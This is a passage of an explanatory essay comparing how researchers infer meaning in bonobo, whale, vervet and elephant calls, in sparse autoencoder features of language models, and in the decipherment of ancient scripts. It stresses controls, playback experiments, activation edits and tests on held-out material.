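The main question was whether bonobos combine calls compositionally, so that the meaning of a pair comes from the meanings of its parts. The team required that the two calls differ in meaning, that the pair mean something different from either call, and that the pair's meaning derive from both calls' meanings. Compositionality is trivial if each part applies independently, as in *blond dancer*, someone who is blond and a dancer. It is nontrivial if one part modifies the other, as in *bad dancer*, someone who dances badly but isn't necessarily a bad person.

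The researchers compared meanings by placing the calls on a five-dimensional map, where calls made in similar circumstances lie close together. On a simpler map with two dimensions, one call might have its average position at (0, 0) and another at (4, 0). If a pair of these calls merely added their meanings, we would expect it to lie between them, perhaps at (2, 0). A pair at (2, 3) is about 3.6 units from each call, so bonobos use it in circumstances that neither call explains.

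Four pairs of bonobo calls met the conditions for compositionality, and three of those appeared to be nontrivial. Each of the seven single calls occurred in at least one of the four pairs. In one pair, a high hoot, which draws the attention of distant bonobos, comes before a low hoot, which goes with excitement. The team roughly translates the pair as a request for attention from a caller in distress. Bonobos use another pair, which combines a peep ("I would like to") and a whistle ("let's stay together"), in tense moments such as dominance displays. Berthet says in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that the team isn't yet sure what that pair means.

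Some critics accept the map but not the conclusion. The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested to *Scientific American* that the pairs could be idioms, like *break a leg*. Thom Scott-Phillips, whose definition of a signal biologists use, said that even bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the conditions. Klinedinst (2025) points out in *Compositionality in human and animal communication* that no common rule connects the four pairs. English speakers who know *bad dancer* understand *bad mopper* the first time they hear it, because both follow one rule. Bonobos might instead know each pair as a single unit. Its meaning could still resemble those of its parts, because two calls that are both useful in an emergency will often occur together and may eventually fuse into one alarm.

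Klaus Zuberbühler, who once supervised two of the researchers, raises a more basic problem in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language of bonobos has characteristics that were previously thought to be*. The team inferred meanings only from the circumstances in which bonobos call. Zuberbühler thinks somebody will eventually have to test those meanings on the bonobos themselves, which in practice means playback experiments. The neuroscientist Thierry Chaminade adds that people chose the items on the checklist, which may not match what matters to an ape.

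In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map shows any meaning at all. The dataset has 735 observations of 30 bonobos, but only 170 are pairs, and each of the 19 types of pair was observed only 5 to 18 times. If something happened 2 of the 5 times bonobos used a pair, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

They replaced every answer on the checklist with a random yes or no and reran the original analysis, 10,000 times. About 5% of runs should have produced a significant result, but 34.5% did. When they kept the missing answers in place and randomised the rest, the figure rose to 84.3%. This test is somewhat harsh, because it counted any run with at least one significant comparison, while the original study reported four pairs.

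Their other test is more damaging. They shuffled the call names among the observations and redrew the map each time. In the real data, differences between call types accounted for 12.1% of the variation in circumstances. About 26% of the shuffled versions matched or exceeded that figure. The test covers single calls as well as pairs, so the objection also applies to the dictionary of call meanings that the claims about pairs depend on.

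Bonobo calls may still have meaning. Most of the 336 items probably have nothing to do with any given call, and irrelevant items can hide a few real associations. But this dataset doesn't establish those associations, so the translations are guesses until a better dataset does. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* sets out a similar procedure that gives each distance between calls a margin of error, which would at least show readers how little they can conclude from five observations.

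### Codas near ships

The 2026 finding about sperm whales and ships is also about context. National Geographic reports that the team analysed nearly 1,400 codas recorded by tags on 15 whales off Dominica, and identified when ships were present from the recordings and an online database of vessel reports. Near ships, the whales left shorter gaps between clicks and produced more a-codas, which have one formant.

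The extra a-codas and the closer spacing of clicks near ships are probably two separate changes. A-codas are normally longer than i-codas, so a switch to a-codas alone would have lengthened the average coda. Noise might also lead analysts to mistake i-codas for a-codas, but that wouldn't bring the clicks closer together. So the whales probably do behave differently when ships are near, even if some of the extra a-codas are mistakes.

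It is unclear what the change means. David Gruber, the founder of Project CETI, asks whether the whales are "talking about the boats" or the noise is affecting how they communicate. Another possibility is that ships change what the whales are doing, and they use different codas for different activities. Baisas (2026), in *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*, quotes Gruber as saying that the project's models are beginning to predict diving behaviour from codas. If codas are related to diving, anything that disturbs the whales' dives could also change their codas.

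Michelle Fournet, an acoustic ecologist who was not involved, thinks the key question is whether the changes help the whale. If shorter codas are easier to hear in noise, whales may shorten them to be heard, much as people raise their voices in a factory without referring to the machines. Biologists could test this by comparing the codas whales produce near ships, in loud natural noise and near quiet boats. If whales changed their codas in natural noise but not near a sailing boat, "ship" would be a poor translation of the changed codas.

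### Labels from the strongest examples

Interpretability researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) puts modern dictionaries at 100,000 to 10 million features per model, so researchers usually leave the labelling to a language model. The words on which a feature is most active often get special weight. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a model that judges features to treat the most active words in each example as the primary evidence.

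A collection of texts may contain only one of the contexts in which a feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to any ordered series of steps. In a collection of recipes, its top examples would all be about cooking, so "cooking instructions" would seem like a good label. In a collection of software manuals, the same feature would be labelled "installation steps". In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described this effect in the language model BERT, where a neuron could seem to stand for different things depending on which set of sentences they searched.

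The strongest examples may also be a special case. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts in a collection:

| Strength of activation | Number of texts | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10 | Court rulings |
| 4 to 8 | 190 | Decisions by referees and examiners |
| 0 to 4 | 800 | People choosing between options |

Someone who reads only the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly will label it "court rulings", which describes 1% of the texts on which it is active, whereas "judging between alternatives" would describe them all. Some weak activations are uninformative errors caused by an imperfect dictionary, but nobody can tell which ones without looking at them.

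*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows that the usual automated score for a feature's description can be too high or too low. The researchers generated ten new texts that should activate each feature, then checked whether they did. Eight features had scored above 0.9 on the usual test, yet none of their ten new texts activated them. For three of the eight, the generated texts may be at fault, because they began immediately with the words that should have activated the feature. Other features responded to at least 80% of their new texts but scored 0.6 or less on the usual test, even though most of them made sense to the researchers who looked at them.

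Even an accurate label may not identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision* points out that one description can fit many features. If a dictionary has 40 features that respond to legal language in slightly different ways, the label "legal language" is correct for each of them but doesn't distinguish between them.

Some recent methods give the labeller a wider range of evidence. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into groups by how strongly a feature is active, including one group where it is inactive, and gives the labelling model examples from every group. It then checks the label by asking a model to assign 50 documents to the right groups using only that label. The label "court rulings" from the example above would do badly on this test, because it gives the model no way to tell a referee's decision from a text on which the feature is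 inactive.

### Labels that name a companion of the cause

Many wrong labels in all three fields have the same origin. The label names something that usually accompanies the real cause.

| Observation | Tempting label | Another explanation | Useful further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word stands near the end of a tablet, before a number | "End of tablet" | It introduces a total | The same word in the middle of a tablet, after a complete list |
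| Bonobos travel after a call | "I will travel" | Another group's arrival causes both | Arrivals after which nobody travels |
| Whales use more a-codas near ships | "Ship" | Noise, or a change in diving | Loud natural noise with no ship |
| A feature is active on legal documents | "Law" | It responds to formal style | A formal letter about roses, and a slangy message about a trial |

If every legal document in a collection is formal and every formal document is legal, the labels "legal" and "formal" will predict a feature's activity equally well, however many similar documents the researcher adds. To distinguish between them, the researcher needs contexts where only one label applies. For a feature, this can be as easy as writing a formal letter about roses, which is not a legal document.

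The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating every description of a feature as a hypothesis and choosing a test that suits it. A feature for the plural should respond to plurals whatever the noun is, so replacing one plural noun with another is a suitable test. Substituting a synonym would be the wrong test for a feature that represents one particular word, because that feature needn't respond to the synonym.

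Deliberately chosen counterexamples test a label better than random ones, which are too easy. Suppose a feature responds only to drug doses but is labelled "medicine". In a test with 50 texts that mention doses and 50 random texts, one of which happens to be medical, the label would be right 99 times out of 100. If the other 50 texts were all medical but mentioned no doses, it would be right only 50 times. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds harder cases automatically by choosing texts on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares labellers that see only the images that activate the feature most with labellers that also see either the images that activate it least or versions of the top images in which the feature has been made stronger or weaker.

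Observers can also create an association without meaning to. According to The New York Times, Berthet noted the circumstances of each call and later sorted the calls into types. A person who does both may assign an ambiguous call to the type that fits what the animal was doing. A second person could prevent this by sorting the calls without seeing the checklists. The long checklist helps with a different bias, because it makes the observer record circumstances that nobody expected to matter.

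Language models that label features need similar precautions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, one model writes the description and a different one tests it, so the original examples can't influence the test. But asking the first model what a set of texts has in common still biases it toward finding a theme. Researchers could occasionally give it texts chosen at random. If it described those just as confidently, its other labels would deserve less trust.

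Even a label that passed all these tests wouldn't show that the model uses the feature. In the survey's example, a feature may reliably track whether a review is favourable while the model's judgement of the review depends on something else.

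## Testing meaning by intervention: playback and activation edits

Vervet monkeys run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, see a leopard, or see other monkeys running. In the wild these often happen together, so an observer could watch for years without learning whether the call itself matters. In a playback experiment, biologists hide a loudspeaker, play a recorded call when no predator is around, and film what the animals do. The experimenters choose when to play the call, so the circumstances that usually accompany it can't explain the response. Biologists therefore trust playback more than even a very long record of calls and contexts.

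Activation edits do the same job for neural networks, because a researcher can change a feature while leaving the text alone.

### Vervet alarm calls

Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published the classic playback study in 1980. They followed three groups of vervets in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, for 14 months and recorded more than 100 alarm calls. They then ran 88 playbacks, filming the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. A response counted if at least one monkey spent longer on it after the call than before. These are the results for monkeys on the ground:

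| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The snake alarm had the clearest effect. Leopard alarms sent monkeys up trees in fewer than half of the trials, and the difference from eagle alarms fell just short of statistical significance. When monkeys were already in trees, eagle alarms made some of them run out of the tree in 5 of 17 trials, which leopard and snake alarms never did. So the monkeys respond to a call with a movement that suits the danger and their location, rather than with one fixed movement.

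At the time, many biologists thought such calls only showed how excited the caller was. Leopard alarms are naturally the loudest, so listeners might have been reacting to more excitement. To test this, the team made long and short versions of each call and ran a second set of trials at matched volumes. The main differences in the listeners' responses remained. The calls may still carry emotion, since Seyfarth and Cheney argue in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication* that a signal can easily refer to something and express emotion at once.

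The other half of the evidence that a call stands for a predator is what prompts the call. Leopards, martial eagles, pythons and baboons prompted 64% of adults' well-documented alarms. Infants were less selective and gave eagle alarms in response to pigeons and even falling leaves, but seldom to anything on the ground.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Julia Fischer, looking back after forty years, warns that comparing only two or three contexts can make calls seem more specific than they are. Male vervets also give leopard alarms when they meet another group. In a later experiment, monkeys that heard these alarms took precautions against a predator, except during such meetings. "Leopard" therefore describes what the call usually does well, but doesn't fully translate it. Charles Snowdon adds that researchers have found clear predator-specific alarms in only a few other species.

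### Are two calls equivalent?

Animals stop responding to a signal that keeps proving false, which biologists call habituation. Cheney and Seyfarth used this in 1988 to test whether vervets treat two calls as the same, as they describe in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996). They played one monkey's leopard alarm to a listener repeatedly, with no leopard around, until she ignored it. When they played the same monkey's eagle alarm, she responded strongly. She had evidently not just tired of the loudspeaker or come to distrust all of that monkey's calls.

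Cheney and Seyfarth also tested two calls that sound different but occur in similar situations. Females often give a long trill, the "wrr", when another group enters their range, and a harsher "chutter" if the meeting turns aggressive. A listener who had stopped responding to one female's wrrs also responded weakly to that female's chutters. If the listener had been comparing only the sounds, the chutter should have been new to her. They conclude that vervets compare calls by meaning.

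Monkeys might give the same results if they sorted calls by the response they require rather than by referent. Wrrs and chutters share a referent, but they probably also require much the same response, whereas leopard and eagle alarms differ in both. To separate the two explanations, biologists would need calls that share a referent but require different responses, or calls that have different referents but require the same response.

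Some signals produce no visible response. Baboon females sometimes grunt to a lower-ranking female they have just attacked, and the victim may do nothing. To find out whether the grunt had any effect, Cheney and Seyfarth waited and then played the victim a recording of her attacker's scream, which can mean that another attack is coming. Across 15 pairs of females, victims looked towards the loudspeaker for less time when the attacker had grunted after the fight than when she had not, and for about as long as when there had been no recent fight.

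But the experimenters controlled only the scream. The attackers chose whether to grunt, and those that did may also have looked calmer. Victims whose attackers came close without grunting stayed more nervous, which suggests that closeness alone isn't the explanation, though there were only five such cases.

### Elephant names

Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) used playback to check a pattern that a computer had found in elephant calls (*African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*). They collected 469 rumbles from 101 callers to 117 addressees among wild elephants in Kenya. On the 437 rumbles whose caller was certain, they trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the addressee from the sound. It was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they shuffled the acoustic measurements.

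The program could have identified some addressees by recognising the caller, since each elephant in the data addressed only a few others. So the team compared rumbles from the same caller. Two rumbles to the same addressee were more alike than two to different addressees, even when the caller had the same type of relationship with both.

To test whether elephants notice the difference, the team played rumbles to 17 of them. Most heard two rumbles from the same caller, at least a week apart. The caller had addressed one to the elephant being tested and the other to another elephant. Most recordings served as the test for one elephant and the control for another, so an unusually striking recording could not consistently favour either condition. The people who scored the videos didn't know which rumble was the test and which was the control.

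Elephants approached the loudspeaker and called back sooner after a rumble meant for them than after a control rumble, and they made about 2.4 times as many calls. One elephant approached and called eight times after the rumble meant for it, but stayed where it was and called only once after the control. Only one of the 17 elephants clearly responded more to the control.

The team tested five kinds of response without correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by five, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01. The results for approaching (0.009) and calling back (0.005) would still be significant, though not by much. Two measures of vigilance, which included raising the head and sniffing towards the loudspeaker, did not differ significantly. If the rumbles had merely been more alarming, vigilance should also have increased, but 17 elephants are too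 few to rule out that explanation.

The evidence doesn't establish that these rumbles are names. The program identified the addressee correctly only 1.1% of the time, no better than chance, when its training data included no rumbles from that caller to that elephant. Different callers may use different labels for the same elephant, or they may share a label that the program missed. Nobody yet knows which part of a rumble carries the label, so biologists can't play the label on its own.

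### Removing, adding and swapping

An interpretability researcher can isolate the part they want to test. Let h be an activation, d a unit vector in a feature's direction, and s the score for how far h extends along d. In the earlier toy example, *dogs* had the activation (5, 2.5, 1) and scored 5 on the plural direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Edit | Formula | Result for *dogs* |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | h − s·d | (2, −1.5, 1) |
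| Add 3 units of it | h + 3·d | (6.8, 4.9, 1) |
| Swap in the score from another text, here 2 | h + (2 − s)·d | (3.2, 0.1, 1) |

Removing a feature tests whether some behaviour depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals, and adding it caused them. Replacing a feature's score with its score on another text is often the least disruptive edit, because the new score comes from a real text.

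A researcher can run a model on the same text with and without an activation edit. Biologists can't do the same with an elephant, because it will have changed a little between hearing one rumble and being tested again a week later. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can also use edits to learn what an internal state does when nobody can say what it represents. This is like finding the function of a call without translating it.

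### Errors that playback and edits share

Exact repetition doesn't help if the researcher has chosen a poor stimulus. The best-known mistake in playback, criticised by the ornithologist Donald Kroodsma in 1989, is using one recording to represent a whole class of calls. Suppose biologists test whether birds respond for longer to local songs than to foreign ones by playing one local recording to 20 birds and one foreign recording to 20 others. The length of response varies between recordings of the same kind with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and between individual birds with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The variance of each average is 2² + 4² ÷ 20 = 4.8, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 4.8) = 3.1 seconds.

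An analyst who counts only the birds will leave out the variance between recordings (2²) and report a standard error of 1.3 seconds. Adding birds helps little, because with 1,000 per recording the true standard error is still 2.8 seconds. If each of the original 40 birds hears a different recording, the standard error falls to 1.4 seconds.

Prompts have the same problem. A researcher might test an edit on "The ___ near the car" with 1,000 different nouns and report 1,000 trials. But those trials all use one template, and the edit may work only when the noun comes second, or only in sentences about cars. Twenty sentences with different structures would be better evidence.

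Unnatural stimuli cause a different kind of error. If an elephant hears a relative's call from behind a bush while watching that relative graze somewhere else, it may respond to the mismatch. Pardo and colleagues therefore played rumbles only when the caller was out of sight and over 180 metres away. In the 19 of 34 trials where they knew the caller's location, they placed the loudspeaker in roughly that direction. Altered recordings carry a similar risk. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* describes contact calls that researchers re-synthesised from a single recording to make the caller seem anywhere from 15 to 55 years old. Re-synthesis can change the caller's apparent age while keeping the rest of the call the same, which isn't possible with natural recordings. But the altered calls might sound wrong to an elephant in ways that people don't hear.

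The counterpart is an activation outside its normal range. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is connected with the bridge, but weak evidence about what it does at normal activations. Suppose a later part of a network computes max(0, s − 8), where s is a feature's activation. If s never exceeds 5 on real text, the result is always 0 and the feature has no effect through this computation. A researcher who raises s to 12 gets 4, and may conclude that the model relies on the feature.

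An edit can give an activation a score within the normal range and still create an unnatural combination of values. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (4, 0) for plural nouns and (0, 0) for singular ones, and later layers use only the second. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), on which plurals score about 2.8 and singulars 0. Giving a singular noun the plural's score changes its activation to about (2, 2). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, even though neither number affects the output on real text. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023. A researcher can catch it by checking whether edited activations look like any that real texts produce.

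Researchers can also mistake arousal for understanding. Vervets looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings after every kind of alarm, so that response couldn't show what a particular call meant. Similarly, almost any large enough edit to a network will make its output worse, so a drop in accuracy reveals little about what the edited activations represent. The researcher should compare the edit with random changes of the same size and measure a specific effect. For example, removing a plural feature should change *run* to *runs* without changing the verb's tense.

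A missing response is hard to interpret too. The baboons showed no sign of having registered a grunt until they heard the scream. Networks can also compensate for an edit. In work published in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the main components that a small language model used to choose between two names, and backup components took over much of their function. So a model may normally use a feature even if removing it has little effect.

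### Readable features that do little

Some features probably do have little effect, even when they are easy to read. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor guide to how much removing the property mattered. Similarly, suppressing most of the features for incorrect answers that Chen found in 2026 hardly changed accuracy.

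An elephant's rumble carries information about the caller's age, sex and emotional state, but a listener that only wants to know who is being called can ignore all of it. Similarly, a network may carry information forward from its input, or produce it as a by-product of another calculation, without using it afterwards. Until an edit shows that the model *uses* a feature to handle plural nouns, it is therefore safer to say only that the feature *tracks* them.

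### Editing a network that imitates whales

The study of sperm whale codas by Beguš and colleagues combines animal communication research with interpretability. It looks for meaningful properties of the whales' calls by editing a neural network. This network, the generator, turns 100 numbers into a short sound clip. Ninety-five of the numbers are random and make the clips vary. The other five form a code, and each is set to 0 or 1 during training. A second network learns to distinguish the clips from 2,209 real codas, and a third learns to recover the code from each clip. The generator is trained to produce clips that pass for codas and let the third network recover the code, so it has to connect the five bits to properties that vary between clips.

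To find those properties, the team drew 2,500 sets of random numbers. They generated clips from all of them at each level of one bit, in 22 steps from −1 to 12.5, with the other bits at 0. The random numbers stayed the same from level to level, so each clip could be compared with its own earlier versions. For a measured property Y, the effect of setting a bit to t instead of a baseline value b is

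effect(t) = (1 ÷ 2,500) × Σᵢ [Yᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(b)]

At normal settings, several bits affected the same property. Their effects separated only far outside that range. The 2023 preprint by Beguš and colleagues gives the average effect per unit above 1. Multiplying by the 11.5 units between 1 and 12.5 gives the approximate total change:

| Bit | Number of clicks | Average frequency of the clicks | Variation in frequency between clicks |
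|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | +1,480 Hz | −120 Hz |
| 1 | +0.9 | +130 Hz | −120 Hz |
| 2 | −1.0 | +50 Hz | −350 Hz |
| 3 | −0.4 | −100 Hz | +240 Hz |
| 4 | −1.0 | −170 Hz | −250 Hz |

The team concluded that bit 0 controls frequency, bit 1 the number of clicks, and bit 3 how much the frequency varies within a coda. The claim about bit 0 is easily the most convincing. Bit 1 is the only one that adds clicks, but three of the others remove about as many as it adds. The team argues that the effects of the other bits level off at high settings, while bit 1 keeps its effect. A separately trained network with six bits also had one that raised the number of clicks, so the result is probably not an accident of a single training run.

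Bits 2 and 4 matched none of the properties that the team tested. But they changed the clips about as much as bit 0 did, according to the preprint's measure of overall change in the sound. These two bits may control a property that the team didn't measure.

Bit 1 also made the clicks closer together and more evenly spaced. The extreme settings are a concern for this result because the clips became noisier as the settings rose. When several sets of clicks fitted a noisy clip, the preprint's click detector chose the most evenly spaced set, which could make noise look like regularity. But the journal version reports that the conclusions don't depend on the detector's exact settings. When the clips were grouped by number of clicks, bit 1 was also the only bit that made the timing more regular in all ten groups.

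The link between more clicks and more regular timing is also the best evidence that the generator learned something true about codas. It holds for real codas with more than five clicks, although the training data contained no such codas. The closer spacing is weaker evidence, since more clicks have to fit into a clip of fixed length.

The experiment was done entirely on the network, and no whale heard any of the clips. The preprint's abstract said the method suggests that sperm whales encode information in these properties. The journal version, published in August 2026, says that the properties are important to the *model* and explicitly makes no claim about what causes whale behavior.

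The later wording is right. If the position of the recording tag on a whale affected the frequency of the clicks, for example, a bit for frequency would help the generator even if whales never noticed the difference. The experiment can still suggest where to look, and its frequency results led the team to the proposed whale vowels. To test whether whales respond to those, biologists could change the frequencies of a recorded coda without changing the timing of its clicks, then play whales the original and the altered version.

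### A habituation test for features

The vervet design could be adapted to test whether a model treats two features as equivalent. The following example is invented. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for warnings in manuals and another for warnings in conversation, and adding either makes the model more likely to give cautious advice. The autoencoder may have split a single unit into two features, or the model may distinguish between them.

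A researcher first measures how much each feature raises the probability of cautious advice, then briefly trains the model to ignore the manual feature, without adding the conversation feature, and measures both again. The control is a third feature, for unreliable sources, which also makes the model cautious but for a different reason.

| Feature added | Rise in cautious advice before training | Rise after training |
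|---|---|---|
| Warnings in manuals | 40 points | 8 points |
| Warnings in conversation | 40 points | 12 points |
| Unreliable sources | 40 points | 37 points |

The manual feature's effect falls by 80%. The conversation feature's effect falls by 70%, although the model was never trained to ignore it, which suggests that the model treats the two features as nearly the same. The control feature's effect falls by only 7.5%, so the model has not simply stopped being cautious. Because all three features produce the same response, the test also avoids the ambiguity in the vervet experiment between what a call is about and what to do about it.

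The two warning directions should be nearly at right angles. If they pointed almost the same way, training the model to ignore one would weaken the other simply because they overlap, just as a monkey might confuse two calls that sound alike. The researcher would also need to use many different prompts and keep the added features at strengths that occur in real text.

A more serious objection is that training changes the network and might create the equivalence it was meant to detect. A version without training would be closer to what the monkeys experienced. The researcher would add the manual feature at several points in a long prompt, following each with text in which nothing goes wrong, and then add the conversation feature. This would work only if the model's response to the manual feature faded with repetition, which the researcher would have to check first.

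## Judging whether a proposed reading is right

A reading can make sense without being right, as the English, Sanskrit and Tamil keys to SIGIL's invented seals showed. Scholars can't ask Bronze Age scribes whether a reading is correct, so they test it on material that played no part in producing it. A test of this kind in 1857 persuaded most people who had doubted the decipherment of Akkadian cuneiform, and another in 1953 did the same for Linear B.

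### Four sealed translations

By the 1850s Henry Rawlinson and Edward Hincks were translating Akkadian, the language of Assyria and Babylonia. Many people refused to believe them, because in their system one sign could stand for different syllables in different places. Sceptics thought that this would let a translator find almost any meaning, and that the Assyrians could never have read such a script.

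William Henry Fox Talbot had an early copy of a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I, whose reign the British Library dates to 1114–1076 BC. Rawlinson had announced that he would publish a translation. Talbot saw that if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's translation after it appeared, doubters would attribute their agreement to his authority. So in March 1857 Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society his own translation in a sealed packet. The Society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Jules Oppert to translate the same text without consulting one another, and a committee opened all four packets in May.

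Hincks had time to translate only 28 of the 54 paragraphs and Oppert only 21, but that left plenty to compare. The translations nearly always agreed on numbers. One paragraph lists 39 countries, and the three translators who covered it differed on only two or three of the names. The translators disagreed more about ordinary words. In a passage about the king's hunting, Rawlinson read wild buffaloes, Hincks read elephants (correctly), and Talbot left the word untranslated. Where Rawlinson read 300 fugitive heretics, Hincks read 300 fugitive female slaves. The four men gave the storm god four different names, and none used Adad, the name Assyriologists use now.

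Where the versions differed most, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful, which suggests that they could tell what they knew from what they were guessing.

According to Torres Torres, the comparison showed that Hincks and Rawlinson's method was correct, and the Society officially accepted the decipherment on 29 May. The examiners claimed less. Horace Hayman Wilson, the Society's president, thought the trial had almost settled the values of the signs but that much of the vocabulary was still uncertain. He also noted that the translators agreed on names partly because they had all adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed. The trial therefore answered the complaint that each translator could choose a meaning at will, but it could not reveal a mistake that all four shared.

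### The tablet with the three-legged pots

Ventris's sound values for Linear B faced a stricter test, because the readings they produced could be checked against pictures. He and John Chadwick finished their article on the decipherment in November 1952, with values for 65 signs. Carl Blegen's excavators had found more tablets at Pylos that year, but nobody examined them closely until the following spring. Blegen then tried the values on a tablet that listed vessels, with a picture and a number after each description. He ended his letter to Ventris, which Chadwick quotes, by asking, "Is coincidence excluded?"

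| What the picture and number show | Word on the tablet | Greek meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two pots on three legs | *ti-ri-po-de* | Two tripods |
| One pot on three legs | *ti-ri-po* | Tripod |
| A pot with four handles | *qe-to-ro-we* | Four-eared |
| A pot with three handles | *ti-ri-jo-we* | Three-eared |
| A pot with no handles | *a-no-we* | Without ears |

The Greeks called a pot's handles its ears. Greek also had a special word form for two of something, which appears here beside the number 2.

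Blegen's question was reasonable, because the spelling rules that Ventris and Chadwick had proposed were loose. One series of signs covers *k*, *kh* and *g*, and scribes left out *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* before another consonant. They also left out final *n*, *r* and *s*, the only consonants that can end a Greek word. *Ka-ko* stands for *khalkos*, "bronze", but under these rules it could stand for at least 3 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 216 sequences of sounds. Emmett Bennett told Ventris privately that he disliked this freedom, and the French linguist Pierre Chantraine wrote that it seemed to make Greek words too easy to find.

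On the Pylos tablet, however, the pictures limited what the words could mean. Loose rules will often produce *some* Greek word, but seldom "four-eared" beside a drawing of a pot with four handles. Even if the rules gave a random sequence a one in ten chance of resembling the right Greek word each time, the chance of getting "three", "four", "without" and "ear" all correct would be only 1 in 10,000.

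The tablet also had details that were unclear or didn't quite fit. The vessels with handles are called *di-pa*, with an *i* where Homer's word *depas* has an *e*. One entry has the form for two vessels beside the number 1, which Chadwick attributes to a scribe's error. Scholars couldn't agree on the meaning of most of the tripod descriptions, though one tripod apparently had its legs burnt off. These problems didn't outweigh the matches, and *The Pylos Ta Series and the Process of Inventorying Ritual Objects* (2023) notes that scholars still use the tablet to illustrate how Linear B works.

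A decipherment can be correct overall and still have errors and gaps. One of the 65 values was completely wrong, and a few others needed adjusting. Judson reports in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that the values of nearly one-sixth of the signs remain uncertain or unknown, often because too few examples survive.

### Two readings of the Indus signs

In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, Yajnadevam (2024) treats all the Indus inscriptions as one long cipher. Yajnadevam claims to make every inscription readable and translates more than 500 of them as grammatically correct Sanskrit. The method is to find dictionary words that fit a pattern of repeated signs, then keep only the sign values that also work in other inscriptions. In the paper's English example, *eel* is the only word that fits the pattern XXY, but a larger dictionary would also allow *eek*, *aah* and *ooh*,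 and Sanskrit dictionaries are very large.

Yajnadevam argues that there is more than enough text to pass the unicity distance, but no amount of text is enough if the spelling rules are too flexible.

Nehrdich (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, tested whether the proposed Indus readings behave like Sanskrit. He ran them through a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and counted impossible structures, such as sentences with no single main word or with words that depend on each other in a circle. Random passages from three groups of genuine Sanskrit texts had error rates below 10%. The Indus readings did about as badly as random German, and even Latin did much better.

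Nehrdich did this in one evening and says it is not a thorough scientific evaluation. The check may also be too harsh on short texts, because it counts a completely flat sentence as an error, and a seal with only a name and two titles might well have that structure. Genuine Sanskrit seals of the same length would be a fairer comparison. Still, the result counts against the paper's claim that its readings are grammatical Sanskrit.

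Other researchers would also struggle to check whether the method gives the same values when repeated. Raghavendra found that the public code contains handwritten patterns for 32 sign headings but no complete procedure for assigning values to the signs. The Sanskrit reading has been published, but there is substantial evidence against it and it is not generally accepted.

Siva Raj's Tamil reading of November 2026 instead used Claude to compare three candidate languages. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) reports that Claude at first told Raj the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj replied that Linear B had been deciphered without one and asked how that was done. The resulting method assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles, arranged as an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude proposed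 what each sign depicts, such as a fish, and found the matching words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then judged which language's proper names fitted the seals best. Raj says Tamil fitted best, and claims to have deciphered 150 signs, which make up 86% of the legible ones.

As a control, Raj's team scrambled the signs on the seals and tested all three languages again. This can show that sign order matters to the method, but not that the language is Tamil, because scrambling destroys the opener and closer in every language. Suppose that 65 of 100 real seals are readable in Tamil and 60 in Japanese, and that scrambling lowers both numbers to 20. Both languages would pass the scrambling test easily, and the evidence for Tamil over Japanese would be the difference between 65 and 60.

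Harsha Garlapati, an information architect and critic of the Tamil reading, got a Japanese reading from the same code, suspecting that the method could be made to work by choosing names that are easy to draw. The result is a serious problem for the Tamil reading because every language has a word for *fish*, so a picture of one does little to identify the language. But one seal read in Japanese doesn't show that Japanese would work as well as Tamil across the whole collection. To test that, someone who hadn't seen the seals would have to draw up equally long lists of names for each language. Rajesh Rao, who worked on the 2009 entropy study, told the magazine that scholars shouldn't dismiss new methods out of hand, but that rigour and peer review are needed. By early December the Tamil reading had gone viral and drawn considerable criticism, and specialists had not accepted it.

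### A Semitic reading of Linear A

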